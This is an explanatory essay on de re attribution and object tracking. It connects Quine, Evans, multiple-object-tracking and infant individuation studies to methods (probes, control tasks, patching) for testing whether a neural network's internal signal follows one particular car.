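# Attributing representations of particular objects to neural networks that have no concept of them

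## Thoughts about a particular thing, and what a network has inside it

In the philosophy of mind and language, a *de re attribution* (Latin for "about the thing") is a report that someone perceives or believes something about a particular thing, which the speaker describes in the speaker's own words. Philosophers developed the idea for people and extended it to infants and animals. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, now encounter cases where the same kind of report might fit.

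Suppose engineers have trained a network to predict the next frame of road footage. It receives a clip in which two identical grey cars pass behind a parked lorry. While both cars are in view, a researcher finds a signal inside the network that corresponds to one of them. The lorry then hides both cars, and when they reappear on the far side, the signal still corresponds to the same one. The researcher can tell which car is which because the clip comes from a simulator. The network outputs only pixels, and nobody gave it the word "car".

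A researcher would naturally write "the network is keeping track of that car" or, more boldly, "the network expects that car to pull ahead". How should the researcher describe the finding, given that "car" is the researcher's word and has no counterpart among the network's outputs? And is the description true of the network in the same sense as it would be of a person standing at the roadside?

What a researcher means by an attribution, whether the network has the state attributed to it, and whether the researcher's method can detect that state are separate questions. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers are doing when they say that a language model is 70% confident of something. They argue that researchers mean such reports literally, that it is at least plausible that models have degrees of confidence, and that the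 usual experiments may still detect them so poorly that the reports are generally false. The same could be true of the grey cars. The researcher may mean "keeping track" literally, and the network may have a state that fits the phrase, even though the method that led the researcher to say so is unreliable.

### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

The modern discussion of de re reports starts with *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine points out that "Ernest is hunting lions" has two readings. Ernest may be after a particular lion, such as one that escaped from a circus. More likely, he is a sportsman in Africa and any lion will do. Belief reports have the same ambiguity. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" may mean only that Ralph thinks there are spies, as most people do. It may also mean that there is a particular person whom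 Ralph believes to be a spy.

In logical notation the two readings differ in where the quantifier stands. The symbol ∃x abbreviates "there is at least one thing, x, such that":

- De dicto: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)
- De re: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

*De dicto* means "about what is said", and a speaker who makes a de dicto attribution also claims to capture how the subject represents the matter. In the de dicto line above, Ralph believes that a spy exists, so the line can be true even if there are no spies. In the de re line, the speaker asserts that the person exists and attributes to Ralph only the belief that this person is a spy.

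Quine's story about Ralph shows how differently a person can think of the same man. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances, and he takes him for a spy. Ralph also remembers once seeing a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, at the beach, and he is sure that this man is no spy. Ralph does not know that both are Bernard J. Ortcutt.

Replacing one description of Ortcutt with another can make a de dicto report false. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true, but "Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is a spy" is false, though both phrases pick out Ortcutt. This is because the description in a de dicto report conveys how Ralph thinks of the man. A de re report stays true under the same replacement because it concerns the man himself. If Ralph believes *of* the man in the brown hat that he is a spy, then he believes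 it of the man at the beach, of Ortcutt, and of whoever lives at Ortcutt's address, since all of these are the same person.

By the same reasoning, Ralph also believes, of Ortcutt, that he is not a spy. Quine accepts both reports but denies that Ralph contradicts himself, because it does not follow that Ralph believes, of Ortcutt, that he is both a spy and not a spy. Ralph has two ways of thinking about Ortcutt and does not realize that they concern the same man. A de re report does not specify which way of thinking is involved. This makes it useful for describing a network, since the researcher may not know how the network represents the car, but it also makes the description less informative. A network with two cameras might have two unconnected states for a single car, and correct de re reports about that car would not reveal that the states are unconnected.

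Quine was uneasy about the de re formula. Whether a thing satisfies a condition should not depend on what it is called, yet whether Ortcutt satisfies "Ralph believes that x is a spy" seems to depend on that. Quine therefore replaced the formula with a separate relation between a believer, an object and an attribute, as in "Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt." According to Recanati, in *Relational Belief Reports*, Quine later gave up the distinction altogether, which Recanati thinks was unnecessary. Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* (2019), describes a way to keep the original formula: if what Ralph believes is a proposition that has Ortcutt himself as a constituent, the name used for him no longer matters. Nelson also separates the grammar of a report from its behaviour under substitution. Substitution matters more for networks, since anyone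 can test a report for it without settling the report's logical form.

But a report can pass the test and still be false. In Nelson's example, Sally reasons on purely general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there must be happy. That person is Bill, and Brenda has watched from her hotel window as he enjoys himself. It seems right to say that Brenda believes of Bill that he is happy, and wrong to say it of Sally, who only has a description that Bill fits. Some philosophers accept the report about Sally too. If they were right, the grey cars would be much less interesting, because a signal that meant "whichever car is in front" would count as being about a particular car, even though it would switch to the other car if the two changed places behind the lorry. Brenda's case is different because she has some real connection to Bill, and philosophers have competing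 theories of what that connection has to be.

A subject need not know English for an English sentence to report its attitudes. Quine sees nothing wrong with reporting a mouse's fear of a cat in an English sentence, odd as that sounds, and compares it to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise. He concedes that the line between creatures that believe something and creatures that do not quite believe it is vague, so the mouse example does not settle whether such reports can be true of a network. *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (Kamath and Bradford, 2023) tested whether RoBERTa, an older language model, *understands* de re sentences, which is a different question from whether such sentences are true of a model.

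### Lacking a concept and lacking a label

In the story, Ralph knows what a spy is and what a man is. The network is supposed to have no concept of a car, and judging that claim requires a standard for having a concept. The usual standard is the British philosopher Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*, under which anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If Ralph can think that Ortcutt is a spy and that the lorry is grey, he can also think that the lorry is a spy, even though that thought is absurd. Evans's reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) quotes, is that a thought about an individual draws on two separable abilities: the ability to think of that individual and a grasp of what it is to be F. Each ability can also be used in other thoughts.

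*The generality of particular thought* rejects the strong version of the generality constraint and defends a weaker one, but even the weaker one would exclude a great deal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of speech sounds. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between /r/ and /l/, but hearing it does not require a representation of /r/ that can figure in deliberate thinking. Distinguishing two categories is therefore not enough for having a concept. The encyclopedia also defines concepts as elements of deliberate *conscious* thought, which would make every question about a network's concepts depend on whether the network is conscious. Recombination is the part that a researcher can test. In the grey cars example, a concept is a representation of a kind or an individual that can recur across contexts and combine freely with others. A person can have a concept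 of cars in general and also one of a particular car.

A *label* is only a word or output class that the network or its interpreter attaches to a thing. (The interpreter is the person or tool that attributes a representation to the network.) Either a concept or a label can exist without the other. People seem to have concepts for which they have no word. An image classifier may have an output marked "car" because its designers gave one of its output units that name, though the unit may respond only to a certain arrangement of wheels and windows. So the missing output in the example shows that the frame-predicting network has no label for cars. To show that it has no concept of them, the researcher would have to look for a state that stands for cars in general and check whether the network can use it in other tasks and combinations. Researchers can easily skip this step, and they often claim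 that "the network has no concept of X" based only on a list of output classes.

The answer also depends on what counts as having a concept. If having a concept of cars required only telling cars from everything else and responding to them suitably, a decent frame predictor might well have one, and there would be less of a puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that, on such a minimal view of concepts, any evidence that animals and infants represent the world would also be evidence that they do so with concepts.

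The more demanding view allows for states that represent something even though their owner lacks the concepts needed to specify it. Philosophers call what such states represent *nonconceptual content*. For example, a person can see the difference between two very close shades of red without having a concept of either shade. On one well-known theory, early visual processing registers abrupt changes in the image, called zero-crossings, though few people who can see have that concept. Psychologists posit something similar for individual objects, called an object file. It is a temporary record that stays with one seen object and collects its features.

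The philosopher John McDowell replies to the example of the shades that the perceiver does have a concept, which they would express with the words "that shade". One might likewise credit the network's signal with the concept "that one". McDowell's critics respond that a concept has to be available again when the sample has gone, and people cannot reliably recognise a fine shade even moments later. The network's signal does persist while the lorry hides the car, but if it ends with the clip and serves only to predict frames, it is hard to see it as a concept, even of an individual. McDowell also makes a more fundamental objection, that scientists who attribute content to processes inside a person, rather than to the person, are speaking only "as if". Many cognitive scientists and philosophers reject this, but it would apply to networks at least as strongly.

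### The signal and the car

A network contains two sorts of numbers. Its *weights* are the connection strengths that training has set, and they stay fixed while the network runs. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they change from frame to frame. A signal that goes with a car that the network has processed only in this clip must be in the activations, because the weights are the same for every clip. The signal may be the joint activity of many units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers now suppose that networks spread what they encode across many units, so that a "direction" in the space of all possible activations encodes what people once expected a single neuron to encode.

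To find such a signal, researchers often use a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given fact off the activations. They run the network on many clips, record its activations, and train the probe to predict, for instance, where the car that started on the left is now. If the probe also succeeds on new clips, the activations carry that information. Researchers usually keep the probe very simple, often linear, because a powerful one could compute the answer itself. The signals leaving the eye, for example, contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple probe could extract it only after the brain had processed them much further.

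A probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe reads. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four things that people conflate when they call a state a representation. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. A state can have the first three properties without being used. To show the fourth, a researcher needs an *intervention*, which means changing activations during a run to see how the output changes. The researcher can delete a signal (ablation), replace it with the corresponding activations from another run (patching), or push it in a chosen direction (steering). Suppose the car with the signal was the faster of the two. If the researcher shifts the signal to the other car while both are behind the lorry, and the network now predicts that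 the other car will pull ahead, then the network was using the signal.

Even a successful intervention leaves open what the signal is about. The field's terminology makes this harder to settle, because interpretability researchers use "feature" sometimes for a part of the network and sometimes for a property of the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from one influential article, in which features are connected by weights on one page and are the eyes and whiskers of a cat on another. Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. The vehicle in the example is a pattern of numbers, and the content, if the researcher is right, concerns a car. The two are easy to confuse when the claim is that something persists. A single unit may remain active through the whole clip while the thing it responds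 to changes from one car to the other. The network may also pass the record of one car from unit to unit, so that no unit stays active throughout but the record is still about the same car.

Correlation does not determine the content either. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Going by correlation alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. They add the case of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the scene, who reaches left for a thing on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a theory based only on information cannot count them as mistaken. A signal that jumped to the wrong grey car would raise the same difficulty, since on that theory it would simply carry information about something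 else. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that researchers may move from the engineer's loose use of "representation" to the philosopher's stricter one, but holds that they must then explain how a state comes to have one determinate content when it stands in causal and statistical relations to so many things. This is harder than usual with two identical cars, because any description of how one looks fits the other equally well, so something other than appearance must make the signal about this car.

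## How people, infants and animals follow things they have no concept of

Nobody can tell the two grey cars apart by their looks, and people have the same difficulty when they try to keep an eye on one pigeon in a flock. Psychologists have designed experiments around this problem, and the results are good evidence that a mind can keep track of a particular thing before classifying it.

### Following crosses that all look alike

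Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, introduced the task that psychologists now call *multiple object tracking*. Seven students looked at ten identical white crosses on a black screen. Between one and five of the crosses, the targets, flashed for ten seconds. Then the flashing stopped and all ten crosses moved at random, changing speed and direction every few hundred milliseconds, while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. After a few seconds, a solid square briefly replaced one of the crosses. The students had to press a key if that cross was a target and do nothing otherwise. With five targets, they still responded correctly to 85.6% of the solid squares that replaced targets. Across all conditions, they wrongly pressed the key after a solid square replaced a non-target in only 4.9% of trials.

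Once the flashing stops, the targets look just like the other crosses and differ from them only in their history. The students therefore cannot have found the targets again by their appearance, and Pylyshyn and Storm conclude that anyone who can do the task must somehow have kept track of the targets over time.

A more mundane explanation is that a student might move a single spotlight of attention from target to target, note each one's position, and on the next round take whichever cross is nearest to that position. In a second experiment, eleven graduate students followed four targets among eight faster objects, each of which always had a close neighbour, so that a moving spotlight would often land on the wrong one. Pylyshyn and Storm simulated this strategy on the objects' actual paths and found that, even on generous assumptions, it would succeed at most about 40% of the time. The students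 correctly identified 87% of the target flashes. Later researchers have questioned the calculation because it assumes that attention has to sweep across the space between targets, and a spotlight that could jump might do much better. If they are right, people may keep track of a target through an up-to-date note of its position, which is already a sort of description ("the cross nearest to here").

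The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has a few *visual indexes*, internal markers that attach to things in view and stay attached as those things move. He called them FINSTs, for "fingers of instantiation", and compared them to the fingers of the comic-book hero Plastic Man, who can stick them to several moving objects at once. Someone who keeps a finger on a beetle under a cloth can follow it without knowing its colour, or even that it is a beetle. In the same way, Pylyshyn claimed, an index refers to its object without describing it. Part of his argument is that the visual system must already have picked out two things before it can see that one is inside the other, so it must have a way of picking things out that comes before recognising them.

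However, people do not always know which target is which. In *Some Puzzling Findings in Multiple Object Tracking* (2004), Pylyshyn gave each target its own identity at the start, such as a number. At the end, people could still separate targets from non-targets, but they were much worse at saying which target had been which. The standard task does not reveal this because confusing two targets with each other does not count as an error.

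### What travels with a moving box

An index alone would not explain how people remember anything about the thing they are following. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed the object file to explain this in *The Reviewing of Object Files* (1992). In their example, a crowd sees Superman overhead and takes him first for a bird and then for a plane. The crowd changes its mind about what "it" is, but "it" keeps referring to the same thing.

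Pirkner and Kimchi (2011) describe the experiment that psychologists use to detect object files. A letter appears briefly in each of several objects, such as boxes. The empty boxes then move, a letter appears in one of them, and the participant names it aloud as fast as possible. People are quicker if they have just seen that letter in any of the boxes, and quicker still, typically by a few tens of milliseconds, if it reappears in the same box. This extra speedup is called the *object-specific preview benefit*. Since the boxes may look alike and have all moved, the memory of the letter must have moved with its box.

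According to Pirkner and Kimchi, experimenters consistently found the benefit when a path linked the object's two appearances, and found none when only a surface feature linked them. But *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence* (2010) reports that abruptly changing an object's features can disrupt the benefit even when the path is continuous. Path and appearance also conflict in the *tunnel effect*, which Peters and Kriegeskorte describe in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021). An object goes behind a screen, and one of a different colour, or even a different category, comes out the other side. People may still see a single object that has changed, and are more likely to if the two look similar. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) point out that a person watching several similar white cars would do better to rely on their paths, because their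 looks hardly distinguish them.

*Probing the language of perception*, a conference abstract by Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), suggests that an object file may separate the feature that picks a thing out from the features ascribed to it. People had to find an odd one out and then remember what it looked like. Their memory was less precise for the feature that had made it stand out than for its other feature. When shown a red tilted bar among green tilted ones, people also preferred the description "That red bar is tilted" to "That tilted bar is red". If the result holds up, the visual system makes something like the distinction that a de re report makes between a thing and what the subject takes to be true of it.

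### Ducks and balls behind a screen

Infants are a better test than adults, whose concepts of crosses and boxes might help them even when the task does not require concepts. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, showed ten-month-olds a stage with two screens and a gap between them. A toy came out from behind the left screen and went back, then an identical toy did the same at the right screen, and nothing crossed the gap. When the experimenter removed the screens, the infants looked at a single toy for 9.3 seconds on average and at two toys for 7.5 seconds. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so these infants had apparently inferred from the paths alone that there were two toys.

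The next experiment used one wide screen and two very different toys, for example a yellow duck that came out on the left and a white ball that came out on the right. Adults conclude at once that there are two things behind the screen. For infants the measure is less direct, because they prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one even when nothing has happened beforehand. If this preference weakens or disappears, that is a sign that they expect two. The table gives average looking times from this experiment and from a later one with twelve-month-olds and familiar objects such as a bottle and a ball.

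| What the infants saw first | Looking at one object | Looking at two objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months: nothing (baseline) | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |
| 10 months: the two toys in turn | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| 10 months: both toys together, then in turn | 6.7 s | 6.8 s |
| 12 months: baseline | 8.1 s | 11.5 s |
| 12 months: the two objects in turn | 8.7 s | 7.7 s |

The ten-month-olds who saw a duck and then a ball behaved as though they had seen nothing to indicate how many toys there were. Fifteen of the sixteen looked longer at two toys than at one. When the experimenter had first brought both toys out at the same time, only five of sixteen did. Xu and Carey checked that the infants could see the difference between the toys. Infants who saw a duck repeatedly lost interest, but those who saw a duck and a ball alternately did not. They noticed the change but did not use it to work out how many toys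 there were. *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* describes a similar result with a toy duck perched on a toy car. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two things only if they had seen one move independently of the other, while twelve-month-olds did so without seeing the movement.

Other psychologists explain the failure differently. In *Object Individuation in Infancy*, Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) think that the task is too demanding because the infant has to compare one event, the toys coming and going, with a second event after the screen has gone. They argue that infants who only have to follow a single event can use appearance to tell objects apart at a younger age. Yet Lin et al. (2024) describe even twelve-month-olds who fail to use a difference in size or colour to distinguish two balls, although infants can by then notice such features in similar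 events. The age at which infants succeed therefore depends on the task. There is less dispute that an infant can notice a difference between two appearances without taking it for a difference between two things.

### Does singling something out require a kind?

Xu and Carey credit their ten-month-olds with the concept of a *bounded physical object*, but not with more specific concepts such as *duck*. They regard the first concept as a *sortal*, the philosophers' term for a concept that fixes what counts as one thing and as the same thing again. They therefore partly agree with an older philosophical tradition that Pylyshyn's indexes seem to contradict.

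Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), observed that anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of the rabbit and at a brief stage of its life. Which of these the person means depends on what would count as pointing at the same one again. Peter Geach held that "the same" is always short for "the same such-and-such". David Wiggins rejected Geach's further view that something could be the same F as a thing but a different G, but he agreed that a thing's kind determines what it takes for that thing to persist. Xu and Carey borrow the case of a car in a crusher. One continuous path leads from the car to a lump of metal and plastic, but at some point the car has ceased to exist and the lump has not. Someone who is following "that" with no idea whether "that" would survive the crusher does not seem to have settled what she is following, so on this view singling out a thing always means singling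 it out as a thing of some kind.

Defenders of indexing can reply with an example from *Object files, anchoring, sortals and the problem of singular perception* (2006). A person may follow a hard-to-see flying object across the sky, take it for a bird, then for a kite, and finally give up guessing. She was wrong about the same object both times. If she could single it out only as a bird, and it was not a bird, it is hard to see what she was mistaken about. Wiggins's side can answer that she had a less specific kind in mind all along, such as a body in flight. Xu and Carey's *bounded physical object* might serve as that kind, although they acknowledge that many philosophers, including Wiggins, deny that *object* is a sortal.

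That answer gives up much of the original argument, because if so general a kind is enough, a person can single out a duck without a concept of ducks. The follower may not need a concept of bodies either. Something has to settle what counts as the same body again, but the way the mechanism works could do that. A visual system that follows whatever moves continuously and holds together would follow bodies, even if its owner could not use the idea of a body in any other thought. The crusher remains a problem, because such a system would go on following the crushed lump. Before the car reaches the crusher, a speaker can truthfully say either that the system is following the car or that it is following that mass of metal. Afterwards the speaker has to choose between the two descriptions, and the system's behaviour favours the second.

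One of several intermediate positions is that object files are tuned to bounded, cohesive bodies. Peters and Kriegeskorte treat cohesion as a key criterion for an object and cite a simple test in which you grab part of something and pull, and the object is whatever comes with your hand. Kristy vanMarle and Brian Scholl found in 2003 that people are much worse at tracking things that pour from place to place like a liquid, which fits this position well. On this view, vision could be selective for a very general kind of thing without applying a concept of it.

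Researchers also disagree over whether an index or object file represents anything. Pylyshyn held that indexes merely point, while the philosopher Joseph Levine counts them as representations. *Visual Reference and Iconic Content* (2022) supports the view that they represent, and proposes that object files are icons for objects. An icon, such as a picture, can represent something without classifying it in words. *Object files, anchoring, sortals and the problem of singular perception* instead proposes that perception anchors itself to an object without concepts, and that inference may then lead to a judgement about what the object is. On that account, the object's kind matters to the judgement "that is a kite", but a person can follow the kite without identifying its kind.

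### Features without individuals

In *A Theory of Sentience* (2000), the philosopher Austen Clark gave a simpler account of early vision, based on P. F. Strawson's idea of *feature placing*. The sentence "It is raining here" assigns a feature to a place without mentioning an individual. Clark thinks that early vision similarly registers red here and a vertical edge there without picking out individuals. Nogueira de Carvalho and Newen (2019), in *A role for the prefrontal cortex in supporting singular demonstrative reference*, illustrate the contrast with an apple. One creature can register only that there is appleness here again, while another can take what it sees to be a particular apple, perhaps the same one it encountered before.

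Multiple object tracking causes trouble for Clark's account, because a map of which features are where would be the same whichever crosses were the targets. One could add a record of which places lie along one path, but then the system would be doing more than placing features. In *Tracking an Object through Feature Space* (2000), Blaser, Pylyshyn and Holcombe removed even the difference in place by laying two striped patches on top of each other. Observers could follow one of the two, even though each patch gradually changed its colour, stripe width and orientation. Clark later treated visual indexes as a separate scheme of reference, richer than feature placing but poorer than reference by kinds.

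Nogueira de Carvalho and Newen draw the stricter conclusion that tracking an apple while it is in view cannot show that a creature represents a *particular* apple. Both of their imaginary creatures would need to separate the apple from its background and follow it in this way. In their view, the creature must also be able to keep a representation of the apple in mind when it no longer perceives it. They connect this ability with the prefrontal cortex, and they think it demands much less than the elaborate conception of space and time that Evans and others required. If they are right, a state that lasts only while its object is in view does not represent an individual, however well it tracks the object.

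### The dog, the cat and the tree

A dog has chased a cat up a tree and stands barking underneath. "The dog believes that the cat is up the tree" sounds true, but the dog presumably does not know that cats are mammals or that trees grow from seeds. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong suggested in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) that we can read such sentences de re, as saying of the cat that the dog believes it is up the tree. "The cat" is then the speaker's way of picking out the animal, and the dog need not have our concept of a cat.

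In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stephen Stich discusses a dog that digs for a bone. The dog's state works much like a belief, since it comes from perception and combines with the dog's desires to produce digging. But the dog knows nothing about skeletons or what bones are for, and it might treat a convincing imitation the same way. Stich doubts that any sentence of ours expresses the content of such a state, and he finds it unclear whether a state can be a belief if nobody can specify its content.

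The de re form meets part of this objection if we apply it to the tree as well as the cat, and say that the dog believes, of the cat and the tree, that the first is up the second. But this still uses "up", and Stich can ask whether the dog has *that* concept. If we take "up" out too, we can say only that the dog has a belief about a cat, a tree and a spatial relation, which leaves out almost everything about what it believes. So we still have to say something about how things seem to the dog. Its behaviour can give us a rough idea, for instance if it looks up in this case but would have run round the trunk had the cat gone behind it.

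Donald Davidson himself considered the de re reading in *Rational Animals* (1982). He replied that the dog would still have to think of the tree under some description, and that a description such as "tree" makes sense only for a creature with many general beliefs about trees. Visual indexes offer an answer to this, since an animal that has one may be able to keep track of the tree without describing it. The philosopher Tyler Burge also holds that perception refers to particular things before any language is involved.

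Davidson's main objection, however, is to the word "believes", and the de re form does not answer it. He thought that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be false, and that this takes language. A creature without language can be startled, but for Davidson real surprise involves realising that an earlier belief was wrong. The infants who looked longer at a single toy did not show that they realised this. Many philosophers think Davidson asks too much of believers, but they have to defend that view directly. "The dog is following the cat" is easier to defend than "the dog believes that the cat is up there" because it does not attribute a belief.

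### Four marks of following one individual

To *track* an individual is to keep an internal state tied to it while its features or position change, and to use that state in later processing. The experiments suggest four signs of tracking that researchers can test for in networks, each of which rules out a simpler explanation.

1. **Telling apart two of a kind.** People could follow some of the crosses when all ten looked the same, so a description of a cross's appearance cannot explain their success. A good test also asks *which* one the state is following, since people often mixed up Pylyshyn's numbered targets.

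2. **Surviving a change of features.** The patches that changed colour and stripes, and the objects in the tunnel effect, show that people can stay with a thing that no longer looks as it did. A state that merely registers "something red" would lose it. Gradual changes make the fairer test, since an abrupt change can disrupt object files in people too.

3. **Surviving a change of place.** In the preview experiments the memory of a letter moved with its box, which a marker for a fixed location could not do. This mark means little if the objects differ in appearance, because a colour detector will also follow the only red box wherever it goes.

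4. **Surviving occlusion.** Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999) had people track objects that kept passing behind other things. They did about as well as when nothing was in the way. They did much worse when the objects shrank to nothing and grew back, although they were out of sight for equally long. People's tracking evidently depends on whether a thing seems to have gone behind something, and a trace that simply fades slowly after any interruption would not be sensitive to that.

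## Testing whether an internal state follows one particular thing

To look for these marks of tracking in a network, a researcher needs a more demanding clip. Suppose two identical grey cars, A and B, drive along a road. B comes into view first, and A follows, moving slightly faster. A's indicator flashes briefly, then the cars look the same again. A overtakes B while both are behind the lorry, and there is a side road beyond it. Anyone who has kept track of A will expect the car in front to turn off.

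The researcher has found a signal that seems to go with A. Does it stand for A, or does it only correlate with A?

### What a probe's score means

The researcher could train a probe to read from the activations whether car A is in front or behind. Suppose the probe classifies 90% of the frames in new clips correctly. If A is behind in 85% of those frames, a probe that always output "behind" would do nearly as well. The researcher should balance the clips so that giving the same output every time is correct for only half the frames.

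A high score on balanced clips may still reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which each word had a randomly chosen label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which label. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call *selectivity*, was 4.5 points for the more complex probe and 26 for the linear one, so the linear probe's success is much better evidence about ELMo. *Understanding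 AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents this comparison as a baseline for probes. However, the comparison does not perfectly isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control scores dropped substantially on a random model, so they depend on the activations as well as the probe.

In the car example, the probe's most likely shortcut is to use the car's location. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar shortcut in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control that can only learn the success rate at each position.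 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the cars, the researcher could use only frames with a car at a given spot and check whether the probe distinguishes car A from car B.

*Conditional probing* (2021) proposes measuring what the activations add to a simpler source of information. Here, that source could be the current frame. It cannot reveal which car is A, so anything the activations add must come from earlier frames. The network may only store those frames, while the probe does the tracking of A, so the researcher should keep the probe simple and also try it on an untrained copy of the network.

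### Five things the signal might stand for

A well-controlled probe shows that the activations distinguish A from B, but not how. Language model researchers have faced an easier version of this problem. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would respond to all of these too, so the researchers who found it also checked that it reached its strongest values only when that particular bridge was in the input. The same check would not be enough for A, which, unlike the bridge, has no name or distinctive look.

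The table lists five things the researcher's signal might stand for and, for each, the expected results of five tests. In the last test, the researcher sets the signal to its value in a mirror-image clip, where car B's indicator flashed, and checks which car turns off in the predicted frames.

| What the signal stands for | Identical twin: B is in view too | Repainting: A slowly turns red | Moving: A overtakes B in full view | Occlusion: A overtakes B behind the lorry | Swapping: the researcher moves the signal to B, then A overtakes behind the lorry |
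|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind ("a car") | Goes with both | Goes with both | Goes with both | Returns for both | Prediction does not change |
| Appearance ("grey, with that shape") | Goes with both | Goes with B only | Goes with both | Returns for both | Prediction does not change |
| Place ("the one behind") | Goes with A | Stays with A | Switches to B | Switches to B | A turns off |
| Order of appearance ("the second to appear") | Goes with A | Stays with A | Stays with A | Switches to B | A turns off |
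| Individual ("that one") | Goes with A | Stays with A | Stays with A | Stays with A | B turns off |

If the cars were exactly alike, the occlusion test would be enough to identify the last row. But A may be slightly larger in the picture or catch the light differently, and a network can use differences nobody thought about. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Repainting A makes it less likely that a small difference in appearance explains the result.

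The row for order assumes that the network counts the cars again when they come out from behind the lorry. If it registered only once that A came second and then tracked A, it would belong in the last row, because the order would only have determined which car got the signal, as the flashing did for the white crosses. A network would also pass every test if it stored A's position, kept updating it, and inferred where A was behind the lorry, so the last row is compatible with more than one mechanism.

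The table also omits the possibility that the signal is for whichever car is faster. A is the faster car in all these clips, so such a signal would behave exactly like a signal for A. To rule out this possibility, the researcher needs clips in which A slows down after overtaking and B becomes the faster car.

### Carrying the information and using it

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

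- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. They concern properties, such as whether a noun is singular, but one can treat "A is in front" and "A is behind" as the two values of a property Z. The information that the activations h carry about Z is then

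I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before one looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If A is in front half the time, H(Z) is one bit. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can be higher than the remaining uncertainty but not lower. If it is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about which car is A.

To test for use, Harding imagines an intervention that reduces the information about Z without changing any other information. The output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, a language model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it loses the information that the subject is singular, both should be near 50%. If it switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its answer may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural. After a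 similar intervention on the video network, the predicted frames should no longer favour either car as the one that turns, but they should still show two grey cars in the right places. If the whole picture turns to noise, that shows only that the intervention damaged the network.

Swapping gives more specific evidence than deleting. After a swap, B should turn off and A should drive straight on, while the cars' colours, their speeds up to the junction and the path of any third car stay the same. In practice, researchers can check only a limited number of other properties. Harding accepts that when two properties go together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. If A-like cars had always been the faster ones in training, it might be indeterminate whether the activations represent "that car" or "the faster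 car".

### When the signal jumps to the wrong car

Suppose the signal is on A before the lorry and on B afterwards, and the network predicts that B will turn off. This would be a misrepresentation of a particular car, because the signal would have led the network to treat one car as though it were another, rather than misdescribing A as, say, a red car or a van. If the signal had faded behind the lorry instead, the network would have lost track of A without misrepresenting it.

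Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activations and see whether the output improves. The researcher would put the signal back on A and check whether the predicted frames now show A turning off. Patching in activations from another clip is a convenient way to do this, but Harding points out that it assumes the network represented things correctly in that clip.

To call the jump an error, we need a reason to say that the signal was supposed to stay with A. Correlation does not give us one, as the case of the prism glasses showed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses this difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. If the signal sometimes goes with B, we could instead say that it stands for "A or B" and is always right.

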